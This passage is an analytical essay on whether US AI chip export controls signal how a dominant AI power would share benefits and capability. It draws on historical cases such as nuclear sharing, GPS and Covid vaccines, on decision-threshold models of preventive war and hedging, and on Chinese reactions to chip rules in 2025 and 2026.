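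The loss of its nuclear monopoly led the United States to relax its limits on sharing nuclear knowledge. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed limited communication of secret data to other nations. President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace in a speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. In the Eisenhower Library's text of the speech, he said that the American monopoly had ended several years before and that other countries, "possibly all others", would eventually have the knowledge. Congress rewrote the law in 1954 to permit civilian co-operation.

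Brazil was among the countries that benefited. An American company built its first research reactor, which started up in São Paulo in 1957, and Brazil later bought a power reactor from another American company. But it still depended on the United States for enriched uranium. In 1974 the United States stopped accepting new contracts to enrich uranium for foreign reactors, leaving Brazil unsure of fuel for the plants it was planning. Brazil turned to West Germany, which agreed in 1975, over American objections, to supply reactors and enrichment technology.

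Civilian nuclear help also turned out to be hard to separate from weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using heavy water from the United States. Congress responded in 1978 with stricter conditions on nuclear exports. A dominant AI power that shared AI services might similarly start to share less if customers used them to build weapons, even if its aims stayed the same.

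Weapons knowledge stayed closed to almost everyone, with Britain the main exception. Lowry (2018) lists the Soviet launch of Sputnik on 4 October 1957 among the events that preceded the Mutual Defense Agreement with Britain. Another was the explosion of Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb on 8 November, according to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*. Congress changed the law on 2 July 1958, and the two governments signed the agreement the next day. The resulting exchange covers nuclear weapons and submarine propulsion and has improved both countries' stockpiles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement*.

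The 1958 law let the president transfer non-nuclear parts of weapons only to a country that had already made "substantial progress" in developing its own (*Public Law 85-479* (1958)). Britain qualified because it had spent more than a decade building what the Act of 1946 denied it. Sharing with a country that far along gave away less, and Britain had its own results to offer in return.

American help diminished when Britain had less to offer. Between 1963 and 1971, during a lull in British testing, the United States "withdrew support from all but basic technology matters", according to a British memo quoted in *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024). The same article attributes today's co-operation mainly to political rather than technical reasons, and the two countries have moved to extend their agreement indefinitely. Co-operation that began as a trade may now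 continue out of habit, which is some evidence that sharing can persist as well as exclusion.

In 1948, a foreign official might have predicted from the 1946 Atomic Energy Act that the United States would not share its nuclear technology. That prediction would have been wrong about civilian help within about six years and about Britain within ten. It would still be right about weapons for every other country, but this reveals little about how willing the United States was to share, because a generous state would also keep nuclear bombs from most countries. The same may be true of AI models that can design weapons.

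### The Global Positioning System

The American military built the Global Positioning System (GPS), a satellite network that receivers use to work out their location. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised that civilian aircraft would be able to use GPS free of charge. But from 1990 the military deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, so that a receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres, and reserved an accurate encrypted signal for American and allied forces.

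The United States stopped deliberately adding errors to civilian GPS signals on 1 May 2000, although an observer in 1990 might have expected the practice to last as long as the country had enemies. The military had turned the errors off during the Gulf War, because many of its soldiers were carrying civilian receivers, and then turned them on again. In 1996 President Clinton promised to end the practice within ten years, and he did so six years before the deadline.

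By then the errors in the GPS signal had become less useful. The US Coast Guard was broadcasting corrections that removed most of them for ships near the coast. The military had also shown that it could deny the signal to an enemy in one region without degrading it elsewhere. American companies were selling receivers, and the 1996 policy aimed to encourage the use of GPS worldwide. Europe was planning a rival system, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on a signal under American military control.

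In 2000, however, Galileo was only a plan and Russia's system had fallen into disrepair. The United States had no serious military rival and was probably closer to hegemony than any other state in modern history. It still gave the whole world a valuable service for free. Competition may have hastened the decision, but doesn't seem strong enough to fully explain it. This is the best evidence in the four cases that a secure leader will share benefits when it has little to lose.

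The GPS case is much weaker evidence about sharing capability. The United States kept the military signal encrypted and retained control of the satellites. It was also more willing to let Europeans use GPS than to see them build their own system, Galileo. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European governments to express concern about Galileo's military implications. Washington did later make accurate civilian access harder to withdraw. In 2007 it announced that the next generation of satellites would be unable to add deliberate errors to the civilian signal. This was a small example of the self-binding that Ikenberry describes, although the government could still jam the signal locally.

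### Covid-19 vaccines

In December 2020 President Trump signed an executive order giving Americans priority for the vaccines their government had bought. Under the order, the United States would help other countries obtain vaccines once it had enough for its own people. President Biden kept this policy after taking office in January 2021. The government had contracts for far more doses than it needed, and that spring it was still holding millions of AstraZeneca doses that American regulators had not approved.

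Brazil then had one of the worst outbreaks in the world, with more than 4,000 deaths on some days in April. Most of its early doses were CoronaVac, a Chinese vaccine. A Brazilian official who based a forecast on American policy that spring would have expected little help soon, and would have been right for several months.

The United States lent about four million AstraZeneca doses to Mexico and Canada in March. In May Biden promised to send 80 million doses abroad, and in June the government agreed to buy 500 million Pfizer doses for poorer countries. Three million doses of another American vaccine reached Brazil late that month. By early August the United States had sent more than 110 million doses overseas, and it eventually donated more than 600 million.

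Biden said the donations came with no strings attached. He also referred to Russia and China using vaccines to gain influence, so he was thinking about competition. But Russia and China had been exporting vaccines since the winter, while large American donations began only when supply at home was overtaking demand. The surplus explains the timing better than the rivalry does, though rivalry may have made the donations larger. Generosity probably played some part too, since the government later bought hundreds of millions of doses to give away.

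American companies mostly did not share their ability to make the newest vaccines. Biden supported a waiver of international patent rules in May 2021, but the version that governments agreed to a year later was much narrower than its supporters had wanted, and Moderna did not teach foreign manufacturers its process. AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish company, did transfer its technology to Fiocruz, a Brazilian public institute. By early 2022 Fiocruz was making the vaccine entirely in Brazil, a capability that American government donations did not provide.

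The delay of a few months mattered far more than ten years of less accurate navigation, because doses that arrived in June could not help people who had died in April. A forecast that a dominant AI power will "eventually" share its medicines would therefore leave out much of what other countries need to know.

### Benefits opened sooner than capability

The table dates each restriction from the law, order or technical measure that imposed it.

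| Technology | How long the leader restricted the benefits | How long it restricted the capability |
|---|---|---|
| British machines | Not at all: cloth was on sale throughout | About 106 years for skilled workers, 147 for the last machines |
| Nuclear energy | About 8 years for civilian uses | 12 years for Britain; still restricted for most countries |
| GPS | 10 years for accurate civilian use | Still restricted, except for allied forces |
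| Covid-19 vaccines | About 6 months before large donations | Mostly never shared by American companies |

In every case the leader shared benefits sooner or more widely than capability. Leaders that withheld a capability usually continued to restrict it, but they did not keep the benefits to themselves for long. Since chip controls mainly restrict capability, they should likewise be a better guide to whether a dominant AI power would share chips and model weights than to whether it would share medicines.

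The motives support the same conclusion. Britain allowed its machines to be exported, and the United States shared weapons knowledge with Britain, only after other countries had obtained much of the same capability. A dominant power with a secure lead would not face that situation. Of these cases, the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 comes closest to a secure lead, and during those years the United States offered to share capability only on terms that the Soviet Union refused.

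With GPS and vaccines, the leader shared mainly when it had little left to lose. Giving a billion more people accurate navigation required no more satellites, and a surplus dose was worth little to a country that had already vaccinated everyone who wanted it. A leader without rivals could still have this reason to share, and AI might strengthen it, because growth from AI could make medicines and income just as easy to give away. But that growth would not remove the danger of sharing AI capability.

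### How far the comparison goes

Four cases are a very small sample. Even if leading states eventually shared the benefits of their technologies only half the time, all four would have done so by chance one time in sixteen. Three of the cases also concern the United States, so they may be a reasonable guide to American habits but are almost no evidence of how China would behave as a hegemon.

The choice of cases makes the pattern look stronger than it is, because people remember restrictions that ended dramatically. A less familiar counterexample is the F-22, then the most advanced fighter aircraft in the world, which Congress banned from export in 1997. The United States had no military equal at the time, yet it never agreed to sell the aircraft, even to close allies such as Japan. Adding more weapons to the cases would make the record on capability look more exclusive, and adding more medicines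 would probably make the record on benefits look more generous.

All four cases also begin with a restriction, so they can't show how much restrictions predict. As Renshon and colleagues' definition of reputation implies, that requires a comparison with leaders who imposed none. With the internet, for example, American researchers published the basic protocols for anyone to use, and the US government gave up its oversight of domain names in 2016. If open technologies usually stayed open and restricted ones usually opened up too, early policy would predict very little about benefits.

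The most serious limit is that none of these leads gave a state a decisive strategic advantage. Even with a nuclear monopoly, the United States had few bombs at first and could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Patell and Guest offer one precedent for a strong state limiting itself: at some points in the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. But it then faced an enemy that could destroy it.

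Excluded countries could always look for another source. Manufacturers bought machines in Belgium, Britain built its own bomb, Europe built Galileo, and Brazil vaccinated its people with CoronaVac. These alternatives limited the harm that exclusion could do, and in several cases they gave the leader a reason to relent. A hegemon with a decisive strategic advantage could prevent other countries from developing alternatives. The historical tendency for access to widen would then probably fail, because it depended on the excluded countries' own efforts.

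The tendency to share benefits depended less on those efforts, so it is the part of the pattern most likely to carry over. On this evidence, the official in Brasília should not take chip controls as a sign that a dominant United States would permanently keep cheap AI services or medicines from Brazil. The official should still expect Brazil to wait behind Americans whenever supplies were short, and to struggle to get the means to make those things itself.

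## How weak evidence can still matter

In the worked example, the Brazilian official thought it 60% likely that a dominant United States would withhold capability, and seeing export controls raised that forecast to 62.4%. Even a change this small may give a government good reason to act if it makes a different course of action the better one.

Suppose Brazil could build its own data centres and models for 61 units, and would lose 100 units if it didn't build them and the United States withheld AI. Building is worthwhile if the probability of withholding is above 61%, so the official should advise against it at 60% and for it at 62.4%. Few decisions are this close to the threshold. If thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a change of 2.4 points would reverse about one decision in forty.

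### The threshold for preventive war

Patell and Guest derive the threshold for the most drastic response, a war to stop the leading state before it becomes dominant. In their appendix on type shift, state B is sure that state A is restrained today but thinks there is a probability p that A will turn aggressive by the time it gains a decisive strategic advantage. As in their signalling game, B loses c if it fights now and V_B (called L earlier) if A later exploits its advantage.

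If B fights, it loses c for certain. If it holds back, it loses V_B with probability p, so its expected loss is p × V_B. Holding back is therefore rational only if

p × V_B ≤ c, which means p ≤ c / V_B

With c = 10 and V_B = 100, as before, the threshold is 10%. At p = 8%, holding back has an expected loss of 8, and B keeps the peace. If a new export rule raised p to 12%, the expected loss would be 12, and B would fight. Fairly weak evidence could do this, because a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 moves a probability from 8% to 12%.

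B gains little by deciding to fight, since fighting at a forecast of 12% leaves it only 2 better off on average. But if A would have stayed restrained, it now loses 10 in the war. A small change in a rival's forecast can therefore matter much more to the leading state than to the rival.

These numbers probably make war look too easy to provoke. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt whether AI can give any state such an advantage, and whether the United States is on track to get it. If B thought the United States had only a 30% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, B would fight only if p exceeded 33%. War against a nuclear power could also be almost as bad as being exploited. If c were 80, the threshold would be 80%.

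### Hedging and substitutes

A government can also respond to a worrying forecast by finding other suppliers or building substitutes. A response that costs k and reduces the possible loss by R is worthwhile if p is above k / R. Suppose B can spend 1 on substitutes that would cut its loss from exploitation from 100 to 50. The spending is then worthwhile if p is above 1/50, or 2%.

| Chance that A turns aggressive | Expected loss if B does nothing | Expected loss if B builds substitutes | Loss if B fights |
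|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 8% | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| 12% | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| 20% | 20 | 11 | 10 |

B should now build substitutes at both 8% and 12%, and fight only above 18%. Having this option makes B quicker to react but slower to go to war. A leading state that tried to stop its rivals from finding substitutes might make war more attractive to them.

Milder responses have lower thresholds only if they offer good protection relative to their downsides. A token hedge with a downside of 1 that prevented a loss of only 5 would have a threshold of 20%, twice the original threshold for war. Some responses short of war are also dangerous. Patell and Guest mention that foreign governments might develop AI more recklessly to keep up with the United States.

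### Trade expectations theory

The political scientist Dale Copeland applies similar reasoning to trade. Liberals tend to think trade prevents war because countries don't want to lose its benefits, while realists tend to think it makes countries vulnerable, and so more likely to fight. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Copeland argues that either can be right, depending on what leaders expect. A state that depends on trade and expects it to continue has good reason to keep the peace. If it expects to lose access to vital goods or markets, it may fight before it grows weaker, even if trade is still flourishing.

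The theory is realist and assumes that states mainly want security rather than welfare or glory (Hu, 2021).

McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, debate Copeland's theory with him. One of his examples is a country that would produce 100 without trade and 110 with it. If its partner cut it off, its output would fall to 85, because it had reorganised its economy around trade. Copeland measures its dependence as the full drop from 110 to 85, which is 25. On these figures, if the country thought the probability of a cut-off was q, it would expect to produce 110 − 25q with trade, so it would do better without trade if q were above 40%. A small change in expected access can reverse that choice even if present trade stays the same.

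One reviewer, Patrick Shea, objects that the country could reorganise again and return to 100. Copeland replies that its rivals might have reached 120 or 130 by then, and that a state worried about its survival cares about its relative position. This reply seems especially relevant to AI, where a country cut off for two years could fall far behind.

Copeland examined 40 periods of great-power politics between 1790 and 1991 and found that his theory of trade expectations explained at least part of what happened in 65% of them. In a review, Benjamin Fordham objects that the sample leaves out great powers that had little conflict, such as Britain and the United States after 1896. The 65% figure therefore doesn't measure how often poor trade expectations lead to war.

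### Japan and the American embargoes

Japan bought most of its oil from the United States in the 1930s, while it was conquering parts of China. In July 1939 Washington gave notice that it would end the two countries' commercial treaty. The notice stopped no shipments, but it allowed the United States to restrict trade once the treaty lapsed in January 1940. In July 1940 the United States began to require licences for exports of aviation fuel and the best scrap iron, and that autumn it banned exports of all iron and steel scrap to Japan.

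On 26 July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japanese assets, which effectively ended trade in oil. Japan predicted that its fuel oil would run out in two years, according to the Star-Advertiser. To get the oil back, Japan would have had to leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw from China and Indochina, but it attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December instead.

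In Copeland's account, Japan's leaders went to war because they expected their country to decline. Japan might eventually have coped without American oil, but the United States and the Soviet Union would have overtaken it in regional military power. Its leaders tried three rounds of diplomacy to get the sanctions relaxed, and turned decisively to war only in late November, when it was clear that President Roosevelt would not give way.

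The main objection is that Japan would have gone to war anyway. Shea points out that, on Copeland's own evidence, Japan would probably have attacked the Soviet Union if its oil had been restored. A third reviewer, Richard Maass, adds that Japan had sought to dominate Manchuria for half a century, and doubts that its fear of decline can be separated from its wish to expand. Copeland accepts that Japan was determined to attack someone, but says he is explaining why it attacked the United States. He argues that Roosevelt kept the sanctions because Japan would have used the oil to attack the Soviet Union, which was then fighting Hitler.

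The case is therefore good evidence that a cut-off can redirect a state that is already aggressive, and weaker evidence that it can make a peaceful state aggressive. Japan was also trying to become self-reliant before the embargoes. ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, an interview with the historian Michael Barnhart, describes self-reliance as Japan's main foreign policy priority.

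Scholars still disagree about what the oil embargo on Japan showed about American aims. Lehmann (2009) considers it deliberate and part of a policy dating from the years after the First World War. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, Marc Trachtenberg sees Roosevelt's policy towards Japan as a "backdoor" into the more important war in Europe. Whichever view is right, Japan's leaders had to act on the loss of oil.

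The embargo was also a poor forecast of how a much stronger United States would later treat Japan. After the war, the United States gave Japan military protection and access to the American market, and supported Japan's entry into the world trading system in 1955. But by then the United States had defeated and occupied Japan, and Japan had a very different government.

### Revealing conduct and causing it

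A policy can be evidence of later conduct because the same aims lie behind both, or it can cause that conduct by changing the situation in which the state will act. If a lottery had imposed the export controls, they would not be evidence of American aims, but China would still be short of chips and might still build its own. Any connection between the controls and later exclusion would then be causal.

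Suppose, with invented numbers, that states that would share AI if dominant and states that would exclude others are equally likely to restrict exports now, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Suppose also that restrictions raise the probability that China builds an independent chip industry from 40% to 70%. In this example, a dominant United States would have a 70% probability of withholding capability if China had such an industry, because the race could easily start again, and a 50% probability if it did not.

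- With restrictions, the probability of withholding is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 64%.
- Without them, it is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 58%.

Someone who used the controls to predict exclusion would be right more often than someone who ignored them, even though the controls are no evidence of aims. The 6-point gap between the two probabilities, the measure adapted earlier from Renshon and colleagues, is entirely causal.

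The official in Brasília may not care where the 6 points come from, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to change the outcome. Dropping the controls early enough would make later exclusion less likely if they cause it, but if they only reveal an intention to exclude, persuading Washington to drop them would leave that intention in place.

There is some evidence of such a cycle. In one case, an American restriction encouraged a Chinese substitute, which then became the target of another American measure. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) describes how the United States cut off China's Huawei from American technology, including chips, in 2019. Huawei developed its own, and in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. By May 2025 Washington was issuing guidance against the use of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. China's commerce ministry objected in a statement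 translated in Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?*.

China might have built its own chips even without export controls. Brookings notes that China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments in the early 2000s while its own network, UnionPay, caught up. No American embargo prompted that. Rhodium Group says the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance, which seems a fair description because the drive had begun years earlier.

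Restrictions may harden a rival's aims as well as strengthen its supply chains. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by a critic of the controls, calls the arms race to AGI a self-fulfilling prophecy. It warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan, where their chips are made, a step it would not otherwise have considered. Any such move would give Washington a strong new reason to exclude China. This is speculation, but it follows the same logic as Patell and Guest's threshold.

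The cycle can also end if the substitutes become good enough to make exclusion pointless, as Belgian textile machines did for Britain's export ban.

### Whether China thinks the controls are permanent

Chinese officials speak publicly as if Washington could reverse the controls. In June 2026 a commerce ministry spokesperson, He Yongqian, urged the United States to "correct its wrong practices as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). After the November rule, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun said such measures went against understandings the two governments had reached (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). These statements are weak evidence of what officials believe, because a government that no longer expected a reversal might still demand one.

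Commentators in China mostly describe American supply as unreliable rather than permanently lost. When President Trump allowed sales of the H200 in December 2025, Geopolitechs reports, the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang said that Washington could "approve sales today and ban them again tomorrow". The state newspaper Economic Daily argued that a temporary loosening could not repair the damage to trust, according to Wang and Delach in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*. They trace much of this distrust to the sudden halt in H20 sales, which left Chinese companies exposed if they had built systems around the chip.

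Even the loosening of export controls aroused suspicion. Semafor reported that one American argument for the sales was that they would keep Chinese companies "hooked" on US technology. Hu Xijin, a well-known Chinese media figure, described the policy similarly and said China would never return to absolute dependence on American chips.

Many Chinese companies wanted the chips anyway. One cloud provider told the Chinese magazine Caixin that the H200 was the best option commercially and that firms might buy both foreign and domestic chips. The government considered a similar compromise, tying each company's H200 quota to the number of Chinese chips it bought.

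AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, but has since stopped shipping them without saying why. Those sales show that Brookings was partly premature when it declared in June 2026 that American companies had no share of China's AI chip market and no prospect of regaining their former dominance. But Beijing had also limited imports, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for its approval.

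China has not finished replacing American chips. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), the analyst Ma Jihua says that a long halt in Nvidia's shipments could speed up the switch to domestic chips. But Xiang concedes in the same article that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time". Beijing seems to be accepting weaker AI now for a more secure chip supply later, as a government would if it expected access to American chips to remain uncertain.

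### What observers learn from reversals

Frequent reversals are a good reason not to change a long-term forecast much because of one new rule. Suppose American policy on a particular chip has a 40% chance of reversing each year. A ban today then has a 60% chance of being in force in one year and a 52% chance in two years, which is close to even.

Observers have had plenty of recent practice interpreting unclear export policy. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says that the reopening of H200 sales and moves in Congress to restrict remote access, both in January 2026, "sent mixed signals". In December, after the remote access rule, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still described American policy as poised between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and called a middle path more likely than either.

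But a government that ignores each new measure may still decide not to rely on the United States. In Copeland's example, a country with an even chance of losing access would expect to produce 97.5, less than the 100 it could produce without trade, so it should avoid depending on that trade whether the latest announcement was a ban or a relaxation. Wrongly relying on American supply is also a worse mistake than wrongly avoiding it. A company that builds its systems around Nvidia's chips and then loses access to them has to start again, while one that builds around Huawei's can still buy Nvidia's if they become available.

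The November rule therefore probably changed few minds in Beijing, which was already limiting imports of American chips. It is more likely to matter in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, which have less experience of American restrictions and may be closer to a threshold. Chatham House already advises middle powers to spread their digital infrastructure across like-minded states. A Malaysian data centre company can't wait several years to find out whether the new licence requirement will last. If it buys Huawei's chips in the meantime, American officials may cite the purchase as a reason to refuse it a licence later.
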